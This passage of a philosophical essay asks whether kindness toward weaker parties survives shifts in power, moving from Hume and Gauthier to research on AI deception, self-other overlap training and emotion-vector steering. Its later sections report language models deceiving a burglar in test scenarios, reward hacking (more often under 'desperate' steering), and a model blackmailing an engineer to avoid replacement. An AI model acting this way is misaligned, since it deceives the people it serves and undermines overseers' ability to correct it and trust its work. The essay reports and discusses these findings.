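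He says people already stand in this relation to animals, and that Europeans imagined they stood in it to the Indians too and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". On his account, compassion should still protect the weak when justice lapses, but in his example the Europeans abandoned both.

While she lies in the road, the injured cyclist is in much the same position as Hume's creatures, so her safety depends on what the onlookers are like.

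### A neighbour you no longer need

Power need not involve violence. Suppose that one of Hume's two farmers buys a machine that brings in his harvest without his neighbour's help. They had been playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If he let her down, he got 5 instead of 3 that season, but she never helped him again, and he got 1 in each later season. With the machine he does better after a quarrel than he used to. If he now gets P points a season on his own, and nothing else changes, cooperating benefits him only when the weight δ on the next season is at least

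(5 − 3)/(5 − P).

| What he gets each season after a quarrel | Weight on the future he needs if he is selfish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 |

At P = 2, he gains 2 points by betraying her and loses only 1 in each later season, so later seasons have to count for more to make cooperation worthwhile. At P = 3, he gains 2 points and loses nothing afterwards. Cooperation could then be worthwhile only if δ reached 1, and δ is always below 1 for anyone who is at all impatient or might move away.

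The expected length of their relationship depends on δ, the chance that they will still be neighbours next season. For cooperation to be in his interest, he needs to expect the relationship to last at least two seasons when P is 1, three when P is 2, and 21 when P is 2.9. She is as willing to cooperate as before, but she can no longer threaten him with anything that matters. Millidge's condition that agents have roughly equal power is meant to exclude cases like this.

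She may still be able to keep him cooperating by giving him one of her 3 points every season that they both help, which leaves him with 4 and her with 2. When his P is 3, he now needs a δ of only (5 − 4)/(5 − 3) = 1/2, while she needs (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, so the arrangement can last if δ is at least 3/4. But once his machine gets him 5 points a season, she can't offer him more than he gets alone, because together they produce 6 and she can get 1 without him.

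He might also care about her. Suppose he values each of her points at w of his own, δ is 1/2, and she gets 1 point a season after a quarrel. When P is 3, he will cooperate if w is at least 0.4. At w = 0.4, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 to him each season. All the later seasons together count as much as the present one, so the total is 8.4. Betraying her is worth 5 now and 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for the later seasons, which also totals 8.4. In general, he needs a w of at least (P − 1)/5. Fairly modest concern can therefore protect her after self-interest no longer does, though he has to care more as he becomes more independent.

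### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that people have reason to be moral even if they care only about their own interests. His argument relies on a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and he thought a rational person would choose to have this disposition. Koons (1994) lists two conditions that Gauthier placed on the argument. Everyone must be worse off when all are unjust than when all are just, and each person must have a reasonably good chance of telling how others are disposed.

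They then have to agree on terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier proposed in a 2013 revision measuring each person's gain from cooperation as a proportion of the most they could have gained, and choosing the terms that make the smallest proportion as large as possible. Suppose the farmers can divide their 6 points however they like. Before he had the machine, each could get 1 point alone and at most 5 from a deal. The rule gives each of them 3, which is a gain of 2 out of a possible 4. If the machine gets him 3 points alone, each can gain at most 2 more, and the rule gives him 4 and her 2, the same split she had to offer to keep him.

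So the bargain reflects what each side could do without the other. To stop people from profiting by force, Gauthier added a condition, taken from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain better off by having made someone else worse off. If the stronger farmer gets his 3 points by stealing from his neighbour, the bargain has to start from 1 point each, and they split the total equally again.

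But a successful thief has no selfish reason to accept this starting point, because he gets 3 points by stealing and 3 from the fair agreement. Gauthier thought that people would not stick to terms they had accepted under coercion, but that should worry the thief only if his victim may one day be able to resist. And if the stronger farmer simply has more talent, he has not broken Locke's condition, and the unequal split stands.

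Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, imagines that Marty and Mary will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate and Mary hardly cares, so she can insist on $75. The political philosopher John Rawls denied that mutual gain is enough to make such a division just. He asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know how talented or rich they were. Someone who might turn out to be Marty has reason to protect him. But Mary knows her own position, and unless she already thinks the two of them matter equally, Rawls's question gives her no reason to hand over another $25.

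Members of a group can also agree to exploit outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Carole Pateman and Charles Mills used contract theory to explain oppression as an unspoken agreement among men to dominate women and among white people to dominate everyone else. Such agreements require trust and fairness among the people who make them, so learning to cooperate with equals can make it easier to mistreat others.

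### Those with nothing to offer

On Gauthier's theory, anyone who can't contribute to the bargain has no claim under it. Stark explains that people far stronger than others would lose by agreeing to rules of justice, because they would give up the chance to exploit or exclude the weak and get no extra security in return. People who can't contribute are left out because the others gain nothing by including them. Being unable to sign a contract doesn't itself exclude them, since the agreement is hypothetical, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*.

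Defenders of the theory have tried to include such people. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute if others make reasonable accommodations, so including them benefits everyone, and that people would buy insurance to provide care for the rest. The insurance works well for someone who might become disabled next year, but less well for someone born needing lifelong care, because healthy people who know their own condition have no selfish reason to pay as much as that person needs. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers answer that vulnerable people contribute by trusting their carers, which makes cooperation easier for everybody. That is true of some people, but it would be odd to make someone's protection depend on whether they are trusting.

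Animals are an even harder case. In *Contractualism and Animals*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers assumes for simplicity that no animal is a rational agent, and asks what Rawls's choosers would decide. The choosers know that they are rational agents, so they have no selfish reason to protect creatures that aren't. Carruthers concludes that animals have no moral standing. Christie tries to refute this argument in *Oversight in the Cannon*.

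Andrew Cohen suggests that animals could gain protection through people who love them. For example, Bob might refuse to make any agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. This would protect Rosko only as long as Bob cares about him, and it would not protect a stray dog. Cohen's proposal, like Hume's view, leaves the weak dependent on somebody's compassion, although Bob can use his bargaining power to extend duties to Jane as well.

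The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this sort of concern is central to being nice, which he describes as giving other people's preferences some weight for their own sake. He discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow aliens, and probably being able to kill them all and escape. Both men agreed that a nice person wouldn't simply do that, even though he could get away with it and the aliens want things he dislikes. Carlsmith grants that the practical benefits of tolerance depend largely on people having comparable power. But he thinks these benefits also help explain why people came to value tolerance for its own sake.

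Gauthier hoped for something similar. He described a "liberal individual" whose feelings have been shaped by a life of fair cooperation, and who comes to value such cooperation for more than its benefits. He also saw a danger in affection, because people who care about others will put up with arrangements they would otherwise reject. In the farmers' game, the stronger farmer's concern protects the weaker one. If only the weaker farmer cares, she may keep helping a neighbour who gives nothing back.

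### Seeing what kindness was for

Nate Soares doubts that kindness which began as a useful strategy would survive an agent's careful reflection. He is mainly worried about artificial minds, but his argument is general. A mind might be kind when it deals with a particular person, yet conclude from abstract reasoning about game theory that it should be harsher. If it noticed the conflict, it might decide that the theory was right. It could then get rid of its kindness and win allies by other methods, without valuing those methods for their own sake.

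Soares also imagines a mind that is kind only to people it can see. Once it notices this, it could extend its kindness to people far away, or it could conclude that the feeling was arbitrary and drop it. Either choice would make the mind consistent. He thinks small differences in how minds settle such conflicts could lead to very different conduct. A weak feeling can also prevail over a strong one. A man may greatly enjoy sneering at his opponents and have only a slight doubt about it, yet side with the doubt after some thought.

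The obvious reply is that a mind can judge a change only by its present standards. Suppose someone offers Ruth a pill that would remove her concern for others and make her so charming that she would keep all her friends. She would refuse, because she would see that after taking it she would leave the next injured stranger in the road. If she values other people's welfare for its own sake, she has a reason to keep caring about it, whatever caused her to start. The man who helped the cyclist only because he had noticed a camera has no such reason, and would gladly take the pill.

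Contraception is an example of people keeping a goal after learning where it came from. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children. People who know this still use contraception and don't conclude they have misunderstood what they want.

The contraception example also supports Soares, because it shows how readily people drop whatever was never their aim. Couples use contraception to have sex without pregnancy, and someone who mainly wants the warm feeling of having helped can likewise do without the other person's recovery. They will be content with anything that produces the feeling, such as a charity that sends touching letters and achieves nothing. Concern survives reflection in a useful form only if it is for the other person's welfare rather than for one's own feeling about it.

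Thinking about how we treat animals can lead people to care more about them or less. Many people have noticed that they love dogs but eat pigs, which are about as intelligent. Some have given up pork as a result, extending their concern to animals that will never repay them. But someone who notices the same inconsistency could equally decide that dogs don't matter much either. In the seventeenth century, some followers of René Descartes believed that animals were machines without feelings. According to a memoir by Nicolas Fontaine, people at the abbey of Port-Royal beat dogs with indifference, made fun of anyone who pitied the animals, and compared their cries to the noise of a spring in a clock.

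Theory made these people callous by persuading them that the dogs felt no pain. Even if they had cared about suffering as an end, they could have kept caring about it and still beaten the dogs. So the reply to Soares is weaker than it looks. Ruth's reason to keep her concern does not protect her from a clever argument that there is no suffering to be concerned about, such as that the cyclist isn't really hurt or that some group of people don't feel things as she does.

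Ruth may also lose her concern without choosing to. She would refuse the pill, but she could look away from one stranger because she was late for work, and from the next because the first had probably been fine. In Byrnes's account of sympathy, people have a constant motive to look away, because it spares them discomfort. She might also accept a weaker pill that made her slightly less upset by the news, because she wants peace of mind too, and that competes with her concern for others.

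Kindness that is only a habit, as in Bear and Rand's model, is even less secure, because the agent has no concern to defend once it starts to calculate.

### Does an emotion's origin discredit it?

Some philosophers think that learning how our moral views evolved should make us doubt them. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) sets out the argument, which Sharon Street made famous in 2006. Natural selection favoured whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. If some moral truths don't depend on anyone's point of view, our beliefs would match them only by a huge coincidence. Richard Joyce compares this to learning that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The belief is true, but you would have to stop trusting it until you had other evidence.

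This is a serious argument about beliefs, but Ruth's concern is mostly a desire for the cyclist to be all right. The only belief it depends on is that the cyclist is hurt, which Ruth can check by looking at the cyclist's wrist. How primates came to have such feelings doesn't affect whether that belief is true. Street's argument is against the idea that moral truths are independent of us. Someone who accepts it can conclude that what matters depends on what people care about, and Ruth still cares about the cyclist.

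Karl, who felt nothing and helped because he believed it was wrong to leave her, is more vulnerable to a debunking argument. If he believes that this wrongness is a fact about the universe and the argument persuades him otherwise, he may lose his only reason to help. He could still decide that he wants to be someone who helps, but he would then be relying on a commitment rather than a belief.

Debunking can also change whom people help. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution explains most ordinary moral beliefs, such as the belief that we owe more to our own children. But they think it can't explain the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally, so that principle survives. A person they convinced would give more to strangers. Cofnas objects that all these evolutionary explanations are speculative, and that if speculative explanations are enough to discredit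 a belief, we can invent one for universal benevolence too. He also argues that moral beliefs based on empathy are open to debunking. If he is right, the argument gives no special reason to accept or abandon impartial concern.

For people whose concern is only instrumental, the origin of a rule matters much more. Hume compared property with religious rules about food. Nothing in a chicken itself makes it lawful to eat on Thursday and a sin to eat on Friday, just as nothing in an apple makes it mine and not yours. But rules about property keep society going, so he thought that seeing where they come from should make us respect them more. That holds for anyone who needs the rules' protection, but a man strong enough to do without it would learn from the same explanation that he has no further use for the rules.

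### Telling the two kinds of concern apart

Among equals, instrumental and terminal concern can produce the same conduct. To tell them apart, philosophers have long imagined cases in which conduct loses its usual consequences. *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism* (Davis, 2017) retells the story from Plato's *Republic* of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, so that he can do wrong without being punished. He seduces the queen, kills the king and takes over the kingdom. Glaucon, who tells the story, claims that anyone with such a ring would end up behaving the same way. He also asks us to imagine a just man who gets none of the rewards of justice because everybody believes he is unjust, and who is tortured for it.

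Experimenters can't give anyone the ring, but they could run a milder version of these tests by having people play the farmers' game and gradually raising what one player gets after a quarrel. With δ at one half, a selfish player should betray the partner as soon as that payoff rises above 1. A player who keeps cooperating at 2 but stops at 3 acts as if each of the partner's points were worth between 0.2 and 0.4 of their own.

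That number would not show why the player behaved that way. The player might be acting on principle, as Karl would, or out of habit. A habit should fade as the player gets used to the new payoffs, and it would not lead anyone to look for new ways to help. To distinguish concern from principle, the experimenter could let players do their partner a favour that no rule requires.

Another test separates the other person's welfare from the helper's knowledge of it. People could choose between paying for help whose results they would never learn and paying less for a reassuring message. They should choose the help if they want the other person to recover, and the message if they want to feel good. Anonymous bequests also separate the two. A woman who secretly leaves money in her will for a stranger's medical care will never be thanked or see the result.

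Bad results in such tests are more informative than good ones. A selfish person who suspects a test has a reason to pass it, and a very patient one will behave well for years while he still has something to gain. In the farmers' game, a selfish farmer who gets 2.9 points alone keeps cooperating if δ is above about 0.95, so his neighbour can't tell him from a man who cares about her. She would find out if he bought a better machine, but too late to protect herself. It is safer to watch how he uses small amounts of power, for example over a hired hand who is leaving the district for good.

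## Artificial agents and decency without human feeling

Almost everyone known to have behaved well without feeling much for others had a human childhood, so feelings they had early in life may have taught them to behave that way. Artificial agents had no childhood, have no relatives, and didn't evolve among allies and enemies. If one of them reliably treated people well, that would be some evidence that decency doesn't depend on the emotions evolution gave us. Engineers can also run experiments on these agents that nobody could run on Ruth, such as strengthening one internal signal and then giving the agent the same choice again.

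The most capable artificial agents are large language models. Such a model never had a human childhood, but it first learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, which includes descriptions of a great many childhoods. Its makers then train it to act as a helpful assistant.

### Can something that feels nothing be moral?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a creature that acted exactly as a person does but felt nothing could not be a moral agent, and that machines can't be moral agents either. Such a creature would feel no warmth when giving to charity and no guilt when betraying a friend. On Véliz's view, a moral agent has to respond to reasons, but a consideration is a reason for you only if it matters to you, and nothing matters to something that can't feel. A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but it doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so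 it responds to her struggle only as an instruction.

Véliz also describes the algorithms that some American colleges use to find poor and anxious people and sell them nearly worthless degrees. Such an algorithm can't wonder whether this is wrong and look for more ethical work. The example fits newer systems less well. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to choose between activities, it ranked helping someone defraud elderly people far below formatting data into tables. Véliz could answer that fraud still doesn't matter to the model, but then its choices would no longer be what distinguishes it from a moral agent.

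*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require any feeling. Someone who has never felt pain can still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Danziger's patients, who were born unable to feel pain, could still recognise it in other people's faces. But they had other unpleasant feelings to draw on, and Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, so their case doesn't refute her view.

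Semler also argues that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and that it needn't feel like anything. For example, you can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any special sensation of wanting. On this view, if a machine believes that helping a stranger is right, and wants to do what is right, it helps for a moral reason. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, so Semler and Véliz are continuing the dispute between Hume and Kant, but about a robot instead of the grieving man.

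A different objection, from Sparrow (2021) in *Why machines cannot be moral*, is that a moral decision belongs to a particular person, who may have to live with remorse. A machine's decisions can't be its own in this sense, because it has no life that guilt could damage. In Sparrow's example, Adam must decide whether doctors should keep his comatose father alive. He consults an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly. Adam seems shallow for handing this decision to an app, though he wouldn't if he had used one to work out his mortgage payments.

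Both philosophers allow for decent conduct by machines. Véliz accepts that a robot could act in accordance with ethics, and Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. A robot that called an ambulance for the cyclist and stayed with her would do as much for her as Karl did. Ao and Wu's "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, needs no feelings to keep its side of a bargain. Véliz worries that if we blame machines, the people who built them will escape responsibility. That is a good reason to hold the builders responsible, and we can still assess how well their machines behave.

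Véliz's argument about conduct is that machines can only follow proxies for what matters. An algorithm that tried never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but they couldn't foresee every case that needs one. Language models don't work from a list of rules and exceptions like this, and they don't make this mistake about vaccines. But developers still train them by rewarding proxies, such as whether a program passes its tests, and models sometimes satisfy the proxy without doing the intended task.

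### Maternal instincts and shared circuits

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, thinks capable machines will need to care about us. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his remarks at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects AI systems to try to stay alive and gain more control, and doubts that people can dominate anything much cleverer than themselves. He therefore wants to build "maternal instincts" into AI, because the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

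Hinton is looking for a kind of concern that an AI would keep even after it became powerful and reflected on whether to keep it. Zhao (2025) reports his argument that an AI with maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, because most mothers would refuse to switch theirs off. Ruth refused the pill for the same reason. Hinton's approach works only if engineers first give the AI the right instinct, and he admits that he doesn't know how to do that.

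The evidence from mice gives some support to Hinton's idea of a maternal AI, since concern for adults seems to have grown out of care for the young. But many animals care only for their own young, and an AI with maternal concern for one country might be dangerous to its neighbours. Hinton is more hopeful. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he expects countries to cooperate because they all want AI to support people and not replace them. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* says he also wants a maternal AI to protect us from systems that don't care about us.

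The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should have to give up their dignity. Her objection would stand even if the maternal AI treated us very well, because we would still, like a well-loved baby, have no say in major decisions such as where we live.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more favourable. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as calling the idea a simplified version of his own proposal to build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed limits. The limits would include empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun suggests, because Hinton had just argued that trying to keep AI subservient will fail.

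The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that the plan is possible. According to TechCentral.ie, he argues that maternal feeling depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. That risk is real, but it applies to any agent whose concern depends on incentives, including one with human chemistry, such as the man who helped the cyclist because he noticed a camera.

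Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, said at the conference that people should build collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a conversation with Shear, includes the claim that the only good outcome is a being that "actually cares about us". This is close to Hinton's goal, but it does not use a mother as the model for AI.

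In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, suggested that some concern for others might arise in AI by itself. He said that companies should build AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning anything that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than making AI care only about humans, because the AI will be sentient too. He pointed to human empathy for animals, which he thinks emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves". He called using the same circuit the most efficient way to model others.

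Predicting another mind by simulating it with your own is efficient only when the two are alike, so Yudkowsky expected artificial minds to predict us in some other way. Even if an AI did use the same circuits for itself and for us, Byrnes's objection to spillover from a learned reward model would still apply, because further learning could teach the AI that our pain doesn't hurt it.

Sutskever said later in the interview that evolution must have built in our social desires, such as wanting other people to think well of us, and that he knew of no good explanation of how. He rejected the idea that genes might point to a fixed place in the brain, because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. He doesn't contradict himself, since wanting to be liked isn't the same as caring about others. But if evolution had to build in the desire to be liked,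 it may have had to build in care for others too.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about all of them might give humans little weight. Sutskever agreed that his criterion might not be the best one. He also conceded that we might not like what a very powerful system that cared single-mindedly for sentient life did, and said that limiting how powerful such systems become would help.

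### Training a model to treat others like itself

If shared circuits don't produce concern by themselves, engineers could try to make a model represent itself and others more similarly. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took this idea from brain scans. People who have made extreme sacrifices for others show unusually similar brain activity for their own distress and other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap than usual.

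Carauleanu and colleagues gave language models pairs of prompts about stealing an object, in which the model has to suggest a room to the would-be thief. The model itself is the would-be thief in one prompt, and a man called Bob is in the other. Each prompt produces a long list of numbers inside the model. Suppose that three of them are 2, 5 and 1 when the model is advising itself, and 4, 5 and −1 when it is advising Bob. The squared differences are 4, 0 and 4, which average about 2.7. The training adjusts the model to bring that average closer to zero.

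In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, who is a burglar. One room holds something cheap and the other something expensive, which both of them want to steal. Bob asks which room to try, and the model deceives him if it names the room with the cheap object. The researchers trained each model five times and tested every version on 250 cases, with objects and rooms that hadn't come up in training. These are the shares of deceptive answers:

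| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The two larger models became slightly worse at general tasks. They also became largely honest in situations the training hadn't covered. In a treasure hunt against a rival, both went from deceiving almost every time to never doing so, but the smallest model still deceived 99.7% of the time. In a story about escaping from a locked room, the smallest model still lied in 59% of cases, compared with 7% and 0.5% for the two larger models.

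These are large effects, but it isn't clear that overlap explains them. In Gemma, the overlap didn't change in the layers the researchers checked first, and they found an increase only when they looked at a different kind of layer. In all these stories somebody asks where a valuable thing is, so the models may just have learned to name the right place. The only alternative the researchers tried was telling the model to be honest, so we don't know whether training it directly on honest answers would have worked as well. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes another way to reduce deception, which is to use reinforcement learning to reward a model for better behaviour over a whole conversation.

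Honesty towards Bob is also an odd test of decency because, whatever the model tells Bob, one of them intends to rob the owner of the house.

A second experiment shows more clearly what the training does. In a simple computer game, a blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal. A red agent didn't know, so it followed the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one into a trap at the wrong landmark. They then trained the blue agent to have more similar internal activity when the red agent was nearby and when it was out of sight. The blue agent mostly stopped luring the red one, even though luring still earned it a reward.

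But an agent whose internal activity is the same whether or not another agent is present is ignoring that agent, so it can neither deceive the red agent nor help it. If the red agent wandered towards the trap by itself, nothing in this training would make the blue agent turn back. Like someone who hasn't noticed a cyclist, the blue agent has no intention of doing harm but takes no care to prevent it.

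The training didn't destroy the language models' cognitive empathy. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly said where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95% of the time. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and want to try the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods.

### Turning emotions up and down

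Other researchers look for the emotion concepts that a model has already learned from human writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They use the resulting "emotion vector" to measure how active an emotion concept is at any moment. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its activity while it is working.

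In one test, a user says he feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active when he has taken 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening dose, than when he has taken 1,000, although he is equally cheerful in both cases. Martin Hoffman counted a similar response in people as empathy: a visitor's grief for a cheerful child who is seriously ill but doesn't know it.

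The researchers also tried eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's. In one, the user complained that the model's last answer had been useless. Each time, the "loving" vector became more active just as the model was about to reply. So the model tracks the user's state and prepares a caring answer that needn't match it. A person who did this would be more like Ruth, who was concerned for the cyclist, than like Tobias, who shared the cyclist's fright. We can't tell from the vectors whether the model feels either concern or fright.

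Steering can show whether the emotion vectors affect the model's behavior. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that detecting an emotion in a model's activity doesn't show that changing it will change the output. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and scored each activity as chess players are rated. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Steering with "blissful" while the model considered an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had liked two activities equally, it would choose one of them 77% of the time after "blissful" steering on that activity, or 15% of the time after "hostile" steering.

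Steering also changed the model's conduct. In reward hacking, a model gets credit for a task without really doing it, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Turning up the "desperate" vector raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The Decoder reports that turning up "calm" reduced it, and that the model steered toward desperation sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and unemotional. A calm tone is poor evidence of good conduct. The same research found that emotion vectors affect how often the model uses blackmail or flatters its users.

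Much smaller models also respond to steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found effects in all nine models it tested, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

This is the best evidence so far that something like an emotion can change how an artificial agent behaves. But the emotions that changed the rate of cheating were desperation and calm, and neither is a feeling about other people. People who care about others also cut corners when they are desperate. To test whether something like sympathy keeps a model decent, researchers would have to turn down its vectors for love and compassion and see whether it starts to neglect people who can't tell they are being neglected.

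The vectors may also be less like emotions than their names suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) argues that an animal's emotions change what it attends to, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do, whereas Claude's vectors change its output without those wider effects. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting mood. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

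### Conduct under pressure

Decent conduct has to be reliable, and language models have fallen short of that. Egan mentions one that learned of an engineer's affair from an email and tried to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated in the reward-hacking test even without steering.

A system that learned to write by continuing whatever text came before might also copy a teammate's cheating, whereas Karl wouldn't steal the cyclist's bag just because he had seen Viktor get away with stealing another. Anyone who tested the system only on its own would miss this.

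People also cheat and blackmail, despite having feelings, so such behavior in these agents doesn't show that they need feelings. A faked result harms whoever relies on it later, and sympathy is weak when nobody is visibly suffering. Prinz made a similar point about tax evasion, which people condemn without picturing a victim. Guilt or a firm rule might prevent faked results better than empathy would.

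### Kindness learned from human writing

If language models turn out to be kind, that won't show that kindness is convergent, because they learned from human text and didn't arrive at kindness independently. Cheating and blackmail by models aren't evidence of convergence either, since people also write about those. Even the way a model organises emotions looks human. The main differences between Claude's emotion vectors correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

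*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that in these models, the vectors for whoever is speaking overlap with those researchers extracted from stories about other people. This overlap between self and other looks like Sutskever's shared circuit, but the models learn in the opposite order from a child. A child has feelings of her own and can use them to understand other people. A language model first learns to predict the people in its text. Its makers then train it to play one more character, the assistant, and it applies what it learned about others to itself.

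A fair test of convergence needs agents that have never seen human writing. Albarracin's simulated agents had seen none, but the researchers chose how much each agent cared about its partner. A more informative experiment would let agents learn from scratch among other learners, then test whether they come to care about one another and whether they still do once caring stops benefiting them.

Whether an agent learned from human text matters less to the question of whether decency requires feeling. An agent that felt nothing but reliably treated others well would show that decency doesn't require feeling, whatever the agent had learned from. Persson and Savulescu might say that such an agent was relying on the empathy of the people who wrote the text it learned from, much as they said a rescuer acts from habits formed by earlier empathy. That may be true, but the agent itself still wouldn't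 need empathy.

No current model is a clear example of such an agent. Researchers have caught models cheating and deceiving, and whether these systems feel anything is unsettled. Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply that Claude has subjective experience. Véliz thinks that anyone who says machines can feel has to prove it, and that feeling may require a living body. Sutskever, however, expects future AI to be sentient. Sparrow doubts that any amount of output could settle the question. A system that learned from human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Even if a model behaved perfectly for years, we might not be able to tell whether it was more like Karl or Ruth.
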